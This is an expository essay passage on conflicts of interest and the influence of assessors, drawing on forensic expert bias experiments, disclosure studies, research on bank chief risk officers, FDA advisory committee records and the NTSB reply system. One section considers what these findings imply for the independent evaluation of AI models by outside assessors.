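A Gujarat auditor who wrote down a reading that nobody had taken must have known it was false. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued in 2006 that much of the bias in professional judgement is unconscious. In a process they called moral seduction, pressure to please a client builds gradually, and each small concession seems reasonable at the time. The professional notices the evidence that suits the client, interprets doubtful points in the client's favour and still feels objective. On this account, the threat of punishment does little, because people who don't think they are slanting their findings see no reason to stop. The remedy is to remove the relationship that creates the pressure.

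Their paper is a theoretical argument about financial auditors. The closest experimental support comes from forensic psychology. In some US states, courts can confine sex offenders after their prison sentences if experts judge them likely to offend again. Earlier studies of real trials found that the prosecution's experts gave higher risk scores than the defence's, but this could be because lawyers hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ruled out this explanation in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by assigning experts to sides at random.

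Researchers offered practising psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard risk instruments. A few weeks later, 108 of them returned for what they believed was paid consulting work, at up to $400 each. A lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes, claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence, made some mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more work. All the experts then scored the same offenders from the same files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, only four realised they were being deceived.

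One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist, on which the expert judges traits such as superficial charm and gives a total score out of 40. In the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Pacific Standard also reports that when the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as in a trial, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, against fewer than 3% expected by chance. The effect was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99R, which mostly counts recorded facts such as age and past convictions.

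The largest effect size Murrie and colleagues found was d = 0.85, which means the average scores from prosecution and defence experts differed by 0.85 times the typical spread of scores. With a gap that large, the average prosecution expert gives a higher score than about 80% of defence experts.

The experts do not seem to have been aware of their bias. According to the researchers' project report on the grants database Grantome, all of them agreed in follow-up surveys that bias was a problem in their field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it. Older clinicians suspected younger ones, and those in the public sector suspected those in private practice. These answers fit moral seduction, although experts who had shaded their scores on purpose might have given the same ones. The lawyers also hinted at future work, so the experiment cannot separate loyalty to a side from the incentive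 to be rehired.

Later results are mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to act as an expert retained by the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court in a child abuse case. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants retained by the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than those retained by the alleged victim's side. Participants knew the case was an exercise and earned a voucher worth a few euros, so they presumably felt less pressure to favour the side that retained them than participants in the 2013 experiment did.

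Otzipka and Volbert also had half of the participants use a technique devised for intelligence analysts, which compares each piece of evidence with every competing explanation in a grid. The technique did not significantly change the ratings or the use of evidence. They describe earlier experiments in which similar exercises, such as considering alternative scenarios, also had little or no effect. In another experiment they describe, letters from opposing sides produced no bias.

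A more objective instrument gives only partial protection, because someone still has to interpret the score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey by Chevalier and colleagues of 109 experts about how they report Static-99R results. Experts who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting methods that convey the lowest possible risk.

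Experts also decide which parties they will work for before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about their willingness to work on death penalty cases. Two-thirds would work for any party, and a fifth would refuse all such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. None would work only for the prosecution. Stronger opponents of the death penalty were more likely to refuse all such cases or to work for the defence but not the prosecution. A lottery among willing experts would therefore draw from a pool that already leans one way.

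### Disclosing the conflict

A much easier remedy is to keep the arrangement and tell readers who paid for the assessment. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias and allows for it exactly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether real people do this. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could examine it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was high, and only some estimators learned of the conflict.

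Cain and colleagues found that people generally do not discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosing the conflict can also make the advice worse. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their estimates have a reason to inflate them, and advisers may feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar holds $20. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict suggests $24, and the client subtracts $1 and guesses $23. If the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $28, and the client, now more suspicious, subtracts $4 and guesses $24. The guess is now $4 too high instead of $3, even though the client discounted the advice by four times as much. Clients may also feel more pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, even though they trust it less.

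Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both reasons in separate experiments in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), and concluded that each can lead advisers to give more biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers a reputation to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

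Disclosure has worked better in other laboratory experiments, especially those that added feedback, penalties or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these successes would carry over to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection is reasonable. A patient who hears that a surgeon earns money from an operation learns that the surgeon may be biased, but not whether the surgeon is biased or by how much.

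### What carries over to assessors of AI models

All these experiments tested people in other lines of work, but AI evaluators are in a similar position to the Gujarat auditors under the old system. Leading AI developers choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The Gujarat trial shows that rotation rules and the threat of being struck off can fail to keep reports honest when the assessed party picks and pays the assessor, but it gives no estimate of how often AI evaluators soften their findings.

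Re-checking is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Pollution has a true value that a second engineer with the same equipment can measure a few days later. Some findings about AI models are similar, such as how often a particular version answers a fixed set of dangerous questions, or whether a known attack gets past its safeguards. Another team with the same version and access can repeat those tests, and Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of a pooled fund for such work.

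Nobody can re-measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. If no catastrophe follows, the true risk could still have been either 1% or 10%. A second assessment shows only whether two assessors agree. If pay depended on that agreement, as it did in Gujarat's second year, assessors would have a reason to report what they expected the second assessor to say, much as Prendergast's yes-men do with a superior. Paying assessors for accuracy therefore suits repeatable tests, but it could do harm if a company or government applied it to overall judgements of risk.

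Those overall judgements are probably also the most open to bias. The forensic experts' scores moved most on the instrument that left most to their discretion. Otzipka and Volbert cite research in which witness experts took sides most noticeably when the evidence was ambiguous. An AI evaluator who combines test scores, expert opinion and a developer's account of its safeguards into one conclusion about risk has far more discretion than someone filling in the Psychopathy Checklist.

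Assigning evaluators at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it would not necessarily stop evaluators from siding with the company. Murrie and colleagues assigned their experts at random and still found bias, because each expert believed that one side was the client. In Gujarat, a central fund also paid the auditors, so the companies they audited were no longer their clients. AI evaluators paid from a similar fund would still depend on companies for access. There would also be fewer evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, whereas only a handful of organisations regularly test the most advanced AI models.

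The forensic design could measure bias among AI evaluators directly. Researchers would give several teams the same test results and safety case, tell a randomly chosen half that the developer had commissioned the review and the rest that a regulator had, and compare their risk ratings. They would not need to know the true risk, because any difference beyond chance must come from who the teams thought their client was.

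## Statistical studies of chief risk officers in banks

The auditors and psychologists in those experiments came from outside the organisations that hired them. A chief risk officer works for the bank whose risks she measures. She does not have to win repeat contracts, but her pay, rank and prospects depend on people whose plans she may have to oppose. Nobody has assigned risk officers to banks at random, so researchers have used the annual filings in which listed US banks describe their management, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which tested them all at about the same time.

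Having a chief risk officer did not keep banks out of trouble. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) noted that the job had been rare a decade earlier and was spreading just as the industry's risk management seemed to be failing. By a broad definition of the role, 40% of large US banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all did by 2008, though the officer's standing still varied from bank to bank.

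### An index of standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure that standing at 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together they held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers recorded six things:

1. Whether the company had an officer responsible for risk across the whole business.
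2. Whether that officer was an executive.
3. Whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives.
4. The officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay.
5. Whether at least one independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had experience in banking or finance.
6. Whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

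The researchers combined the six features into a single index using principal component analysis, which weights the features so that the index captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. This meant they didn't have to decide which feature matters most. But the weights reflect how the features vary together, so a feature with a large weight may not have a large effect on risk.

Most of the officers ranked fairly low. About 81% of the annual observations of banks included a risk officer, but only 40% had one with executive rank and 21% had one among the five best paid. Companies must disclose pay only for those five, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that other risk officers earned slightly less than the fifth. That probably overstates the pay of the least powerful officers, which should make any benefit of standing harder to detect.

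The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 days). For the average bank it was 4.7%. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 10.6% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. It also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these crisis estimates because the estimates compare different banks at one moment.

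Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index went with a fairly consistent but modest reduction in tail risk, between 5.4% and 13.2% depending on the method. A bank whose shares would otherwise have fallen by 4.7% on its worst days would have seen them fall by 4.1% to 4.4%.

It is less clear which risks the stronger officers prevented. Banks with high index scores initially seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link disappeared once the researchers allowed more flexibly for the largest banks' disproportionately large holdings. Ellul and Yerramilli also found no link between a bank's score before the crisis and the volume of derivatives it traded during the crisis.

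### Whom the officer reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined the risk officer's place in the hierarchy separately from other features. It compared the share returns of 372 US banks from July 2007 to December 2008 with how each bank had organised risk management in 2006. The average bank lost 38% of its market value. The 49 banks whose risk officer sat on the executive board, the top management team, did no better than the rest.

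Reporting lines seemed to matter much more. Among 85 mostly larger banks that published enough detail, those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, returns were about 28 points lower. Aebi and colleagues attribute the gap to a conflict of interest. A chief executive who wants growth can keep the risk officer's concerns off the agenda unless the officer can take them directly to the board.

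These effects are very large, but only seven banks had a risk officer who reported to the board and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, while the other 72 fell into neither group. One or two unusual banks could therefore account for much of either result. Share returns also measure only indirectly whether anyone listened to the risk officer, although Aebi and colleagues found a similar pattern using return on equity, a measure of profit.

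They also found that having a board risk committee was associated with worse returns unless it met often. In their main estimate, banks with a committee had returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher, so a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the difference. In the full sample, banks with more directors from banking and insurance also did worse, which fits poorly with an index that counts a risk committee's financial experience as a strength.

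### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

These results could arise simply because cautious banks are more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Banks planning to take large risks might instead be more likely to appoint them, because they have more need of one. In that case, the results would understate the benefit of a powerful risk officer.

Ellul and Yerramilli used Russia's 1998 debt default, which caused banks heavy losses, to see which pattern was more common. The banks with the worst losses had lower scores than other banks over the next decade, and their scores rose no faster. If banks strengthened their controls in proportion to their risks, those banks should have raised their scores the most. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes both its losses and the status of its risk officer. Aebi and colleagues similarly found that, among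 248 banks, those that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008.

Comparing each bank with itself in other years partly addresses this problem, because it removes the influence of any culture that stays the same. Ellul and Yerramilli still found less tail risk in the year after a bank's score rose, and the 13.2% estimate comes from this comparison. But culture can change. A new chief executive who wants a safer bank might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year, and the drop in risk from the sale would then look like an effect of the promotion.

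To deal with that, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from the average rise in the scores of other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. A change in the bank's own preferences could not have caused its peers' reforms. The negative link with tail risk remained. However, the method assumes that the peers' reforms affected the bank only through its own risk management. Banks of similar size compete for the same business and often face the same supervisors, so other changes may well have affected them at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli accept that strong risk officers and changing preferences probably both play a part, and that their effects are very hard to separate.

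### More risk officers, more derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied 157 banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and complex derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults.

Pernell and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is that regulators wanted chief risk officers to limit risk, but the experts who took the jobs aimed to maximise risk-adjusted returns, or profit per unit of measured risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell explained that these officers thought the gap between a bank's risk and its limits did nothing for shareholders. They promoted derivatives as a way to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits".

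Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank is willing to lose up to $100 million in a bad month and its models put its current exposure at $70 million. A chief risk officer who wants to minimise risk is content with that. One who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns sees $30 million of unused capacity and approves trades that raise the measured exposure to $98 million. If the models understate the risk and losses come out 30% higher than they predicted, the bank loses $91 million under the first officer, which is within its limit. Under the second it loses about $127 million, even though both officers followed the rules and reported their findings honestly.

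The second mechanism is moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to behave irresponsibly after doing something responsible. Pernell and colleagues extend the idea to organisations. Once a bank has appointed a risk officer, its other managers may relax because risk is now somebody else's job. Similarly, in experiments by Cain and colleagues, advisers felt entitled to exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. A safety committee in an AI company could conceivably have the same effect on the people who build the models.

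The officers' failure looks like capture through a shared outlook, since they judged risk by the same standard as the traders they were supposed to restrain. The University of Toronto compared the appointments to making a pyromaniac the fire warden, but that goes too far, because a pyromaniac wants a fire and these officers presumably thought their models kept the bank safe.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading businesses had higher index scores the following year, which they take to mean that riskier banks build stronger controls. Some of the link that Pernell and colleagues found could therefore exist because banks already moving into derivatives hired risk officers. Derivatives can also reduce risk, so larger holdings alone do not show that a bank became riskier.

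### What happened when the law required the office

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the financial crisis, gave researchers a way around the problem that banks choose whether to have a chief risk officer, because it led some banks to create the position when they had not chosen to. The act and the rules that followed required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee.

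*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used the law as a natural experiment. It covered 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, with tail risk as a further measure.

Their first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Both groups of banks were above the size threshold, but the treated banks lacked the committee or officer when the law passed, while the comparison banks already complied. If the new office reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the treated banks. Changes that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the crisis, cancel out.

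Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied risk committees using 14 treated banks and 38 comparison banks, and found no significant difference in how far risk fell. For chief risk officers, they had only four treated banks and 19 comparison banks. Risk at those four banks appeared to rise, relative to the comparison banks, by 23% of the typical level.

The apparent rise is probably an after-effect of the crisis. If volatility fell from 40 to 20 at banks that already had a risk officer, and from 32 to 16 at banks forced to appoint one (again, the figures are invented), both groups would have halved their risk. But the method compares the absolute falls, 20 and 16, so it would count the difference as a rise of 4 caused by the new officers. Something like this seems to have happened, because risk had climbed higher during the crisis at the banks that already had the committee or officer, so it had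 further to fall. When the researchers dropped 2008 and 2009 from the data, the effect of the officers was no longer significant.

The second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above a threshold with banks just below it. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law requires only the larger one to have a risk committee. A sudden change in risk at $10 billion would therefore suggest that the committee caused it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no such change among banks with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion. They could not run the same test for risk officers, because only two suitable banks were just below the $50 billion threshold and only one was just above it.

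Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that neither committees nor officers had a causal effect on risk. The evidence is reasonable for committees, but the evidence for officers comes from four banks. A sample that small could easily miss a benefit of 5% to 13%, the range that Ellul and Yerramilli estimated. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also found that the average number of times a bank used the word "risk" in its yearly filing rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but the new offices do not explain the increase.

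### Why the four studies disagree

The four studies compare different things, and this accounts for much of the conflict.

| | What differed between the banks | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Officer's rank and pay, and board oversight | Share price falls on the worst days | Smaller falls with higher scores |
| Aebi and colleagues | Whom the officer reported to | Share returns in the crisis | Better under the board, worse under the chief executive |
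| Pernell and colleagues | Whether the bank had appointed an officer | Holdings of new derivatives | Larger after an appointment |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law forced the bank to create the office | Share price volatility | No reliable change |

Studies define a chief risk officer differently. Ellul and Yerramilli included chief credit and compliance officers with company-wide duties, whereas the Cleveland researchers required the word "risk" in the job title. Under the first definition, every bank already had a chief risk officer two years before the law requiring one was passed.

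A risk office that a bank chooses to create may also work differently from one the law requires. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary of a later version of the Cleveland paper, suggests that the banks with most to gain from a risk officer may already have had one. The law would then have affected only the banks where an officer was least useful or least welcome. A null result among those banks is compatible with a real benefit elsewhere, but it is still discouraging for a regulator, since a mandate is meant to change the reluctant banks.

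How much power a chief risk officer has probably matters more than whether a bank has one. The two studies that looked only at whether the office existed found no benefit, while the two that looked at its power found some. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012. That loss fits the pattern, though a single case can't establish it.

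No single sign of a risk officer's standing has been reliably linked to better results, though. A seat on the executive board made no difference to returns in Aebi and colleagues' data. When Ellul and Yerramilli split their index in two, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight, and higher profits with the risk officer's relative pay. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither half was significantly linked to tail risk. A law that required a particular salary or job title might therefore achieve little.

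Lower risk is also an imperfect measure of success, because a bank that watches its risks more closely may find that it has been taking too little risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have responded to the new offices by taking more risk and others by taking less, so that the average showed no clear change. None of the four studies observed an officer giving a warning or an executive responding to it, so they measure influence only through its indirect effects on share prices and balance sheets.

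### Business partner or check

Anette Mikes, an accounting scholar, observed that process more closely in her field research on risk officers at several banks. She found that they disagreed about what it meant to be a partner to the business. Some wanted to advise on important decisions as experts. Others wanted to build risk measures into the bank's formal system for judging its divisions. Mikes also distinguished enthusiasts for quantitative models, who were willing to base decisions on the models' results, from sceptics, who treated those results as a starting point for judgement. The officers whom Pernell and colleagues describe sound like the enthusiasts.

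*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) followed risk managers at two large British banks for five years. It found that their influence depended heavily on making tools, such as reports and scenario exercises, that other managers could use in their own decisions. The tools had to be simple enough for outsiders to understand, but if managers could use them without help, they no longer needed the risk managers. The most successful risk managers put their expertise into a form that others could follow and stayed closely involved in interpreting the results.

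This is a form of real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because an officer who supplies the terms in which executives discuss a decision can shape it without the power to block it. Working this closely with executives can compromise her independence. A risk officer who helps design a new loan product hears about it early and can remove its worst features, but when she has to judge six months later whether the product is too risky, she is partly judging her own work. An officer who stays out of the design remains independent but may not see the product until the bank has promised it to customers. Dual reporting to the chief executive and the board lets an officer work closely with managers and still take concerns to the board, though she may be reluctant to do so against people she works with every day.

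Some of a chief risk officer's influence may not be visible. One consultant told Banking Dive that a risk officer who disagrees with the other executives won't always win, but can make them all think more broadly.

### HBOS and Silicon Valley Bank

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, before the financial crisis. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed Moore around the end of 2004, and the top risk job went to a sales manager who, according to Moore, had no background in risk management. HBOS denied that it dismissed Moore because of his warnings. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated at the bank's request and rejected Moore's claims. In 2008 a rival bank and the government had to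 rescue HBOS.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the collapse in *An Accident Waiting to Happen* (2013). It found that the central risk function had lower status than the divisions that made the loans. Successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. This resembles the rehire incentive, except that the reward is a career inside the company rather than another contract. Moore was not fully vindicated, because the warnings mainly concerned sales of products to ordinary customers, while the largest losses came from corporate lending.

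Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months after the previous one gave up the role in April 2022. During that time, interest rates rose sharply and the value of the bank's long-term bonds fell. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its board's risk committee had met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, so the bank would have scored well on the measure of committee activity in Ellul and Yerramilli's index.

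The vacancy probably did not cause the collapse by itself. The bank had bought most of the bonds while it had a risk officer. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published in April 2023, found that the bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. When the bank's model showed another breach in 2022, managers changed the assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, which brought the measured risk back down even though the bank still held the same bonds.

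## Counts of how often official advice is followed

Some government advisers, unlike risk officers in banks, vote or make recommendations in public, so researchers can compare each piece of advice with what officials then did. Several groups have done this for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US.

### Votes on medicines

The FDA relies on more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Most members are doctors and scientists from outside the agency, and a few represent patients, consumers or industry. At a typical meeting, the company and FDA staff present their evidence on a drug, members of the public speak, and the committee takes a nonbinding vote on a question such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

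Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. Of these, 271 concerned a new product, 78 a new use for an existing one and 27 a safety measure, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA's final action went against the committee's advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee had advised, and in the rest it was less restrictive. The FDA disagreed more often when the committee was divided, and more often on safety measures than on approvals.

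Zhang and colleagues found no link between disagreement and the members' conflicts of interest, media coverage or statements by public speakers. Conflicts of interest could still have biased the members' votes. If members with industry ties leaned towards approval, and FDA officials leaned the same way for their own reasons, the two would agree and the bias would not appear in the data. A test for bias would have to compare how members with and without such ties voted on the same drug.

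Daval, Teng and colleagues studied 409 meetings of the FDA's drug advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 (*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, 2023). The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that the researchers could compare, or 88%. When the FDA disagreed with its advisers about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than they were. It approved 20 drugs after a negative vote and never approved five that had received a positive one.

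The two studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they followed the drugs for different lengths of time. Zhang and colleagues stopped after one year, while Daval and colleagues checked after one year and again in November 2022.

| New drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Negative vote, approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
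| Overall agreement | 86% | 88% |

After one year, the FDA had been the stricter side in 22 of 30 disagreements (73%), almost exactly the share Zhang and colleagues found. It later approved most of the remaining drugs with positive votes and some of those with negative votes. (The totals in the last column are smaller because eight votes were each replaced by a second vote on the same drug.) Zhang and colleagues also included medical devices and earlier years, which may explain why they found more disagreement overall.

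The FDA is not always overruling its advisers when it approves a drug after a negative vote. Among the drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, long enough for a company to produce new evidence. In six cases the FDA went back to the committee and approved the drug after the committee changed its mind. Usually it did not go back, so nobody knows whether the new evidence would have persuaded the advisers. The cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib are clearer cases of overruling, because the committee advised waiting for trial results and the FDA approved both drugs before the results arrived.

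### Asking less often

An agreement rate covers only the decisions on which the FDA sought advice, and the agency did so less often over time. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs the FDA approved in 2010 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Over the whole period, committees reviewed 114 of 482 approved drugs, or 24%, according to RAPS.

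The agreement rate did not decline to match, so anyone who watched only that rate would have missed the change. An AI developer could similarly show outside evaluators one model in ten, act on everything they found, and truthfully report that it had followed all the advice it received.

The fall may have innocent explanations. Meetings are expensive, and the FDA may have reserved them for harder cases. The pandemic disrupted its work, although it could hold meetings online. But the FDA also avoided going back to advisers who had already disagreed with it. In 2021 its vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine for the general population. A few months later, the FDA authorised one without consulting the committee again.

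A 2007 law meant to discourage this requires the FDA to consult a committee before approving a drug with a wholly new active ingredient, or to explain in its letter to the company why it did not. Most of the fall in committee reviews came after the law took effect. An agency can evidently meet a duty to give reasons by writing a short paragraph that few people read. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, argues that the FDA has abused its discretion and that Congress should require it to consult committees far more often.

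### The approval of aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overruling an advisory committee is aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. It is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019, after an independent monitoring committee concluded that they were unlikely to show that the drug worked. Three months later, Biogen and FDA staff formed a working group to re-examine the data. *The High Price of Aduhelm’s Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the following year.

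In November 2020 the FDA put the drug to its committee on nervous system drugs. The members received a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had written together, a format the agency had previously used only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. This drug had no such agreement, because the FDA's own statisticians had doubts about the data. During drafting, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in the company's section. Even so, none of the members voted to recommend approval.

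In April 2021 an internal council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback. For nine months the agency had been considering the drug for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. It then switched to accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something thought to predict a benefit, in this case the amount of plaque. After three weeks of review by this route, the FDA was ready to approve the drug, and it did so on 7 June. The committee had voted five months before the switch, on a question about ordinary approval that the FDA later set aside.

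The FDA explained its decision only after making it. According to RAPS, the agency acknowledged that the committee disagreed and said that experts often differ over complex data. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that the agency's reviewers also worked hard to rebut the committee's criticisms, citing data from two other experimental antibodies. The committee may have influenced the choice of accelerated approval, since that route obliged Biogen to run another trial. However, senior FDA officials told the House committees that the switch came after the internal council's feedback. The committee's vote seems to have had no effect on whether the FDA let the drug onto the market.

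The committee's vote on aducanumab may have mattered more to others than to the FDA. Three committee members resigned, Medicare severely restricted payment for the drug, and Biogen stopped marketing it (Fortune, 2022). Medicare could have reached the same view from the trial data alone, but the committee's public vote made that view easier to defend. A count of agreement leaves all of this out. Daval and colleagues, one of whom was among the three who resigned, record aducanumab only as one mismatch in 298 votes.

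### Committees in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to stop asking committees about individual drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quoted him as saying "I don't think they're needed", partly because the FDA had begun publishing its letters refusing applications. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that the letters explain decisions already made, whereas meetings let outsiders challenge a plan beforehand. Lurie has the better argument, because advice can influence a decision only before it is made.

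The FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024 (Lawrence, 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, which used a narrower count by the bank Jefferies, reported that the agency went against three of seven votes that year, compared with 16% between 2020 and 2024. Seven votes are too few to prove that the FDA had become more likely to go against its committees, because even at the earlier 16% rate it would go against at least three votes in seven about 9% of the time.

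The FDA then held no meetings on drug applications for nine months. It resumed them on 30 April 2026, and the officials most sceptical of committees left at around the same time. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, restored the routine use of committees and asked them about some of his predecessor's most disputed decisions. In June a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had refused to review in February (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July another voted 10–3 for a melanoma treatment that the FDA had rejected twice, and 9–3 against a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The cell therapy's maker responded by preparing to submit more data.

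The revival has also raised doubts about who sits on the committees. Three agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now has to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. In July a committee on pharmacy-made medicines narrowly recommended allowing four peptides, short chains of amino acids that people take for wound healing, weight loss and other purposes. The FDA had restricted all four on safety grounds three years earlier, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favours them (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Seven members had ties to peptide businesses (BioCentury, 2026, *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility*). The close votes suggest that the committee wasn't simply a rubber stamp. But if the FDA now lifts the restrictions, the decision will count as another case of the agency following its advisers.

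At the end of September the FDA (2026) called the committees "a cornerstone" of its work and began a national search for new members. Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that the agency changed leaders again two months later. The committees returned largely because a new commissioner wanted them, and the next one could cut them back just as easily.

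### An adviser who is owed a reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It publishes its findings and sends recommendations to whoever can act on them, often the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. The Board cannot write rules, impose fines or ground an aircraft itself. Unlike the FDA's committees, it chooses its own questions without waiting to be asked.

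The law also requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to reply in writing to each of the Board's recommendations within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, and give reasons for any refusal. The recommendations and replies are public. The Board then grades what the recipient has done. For example, it marks a recommendation "Closed—Acceptable Action" when the recipient has finished work that complies with it.

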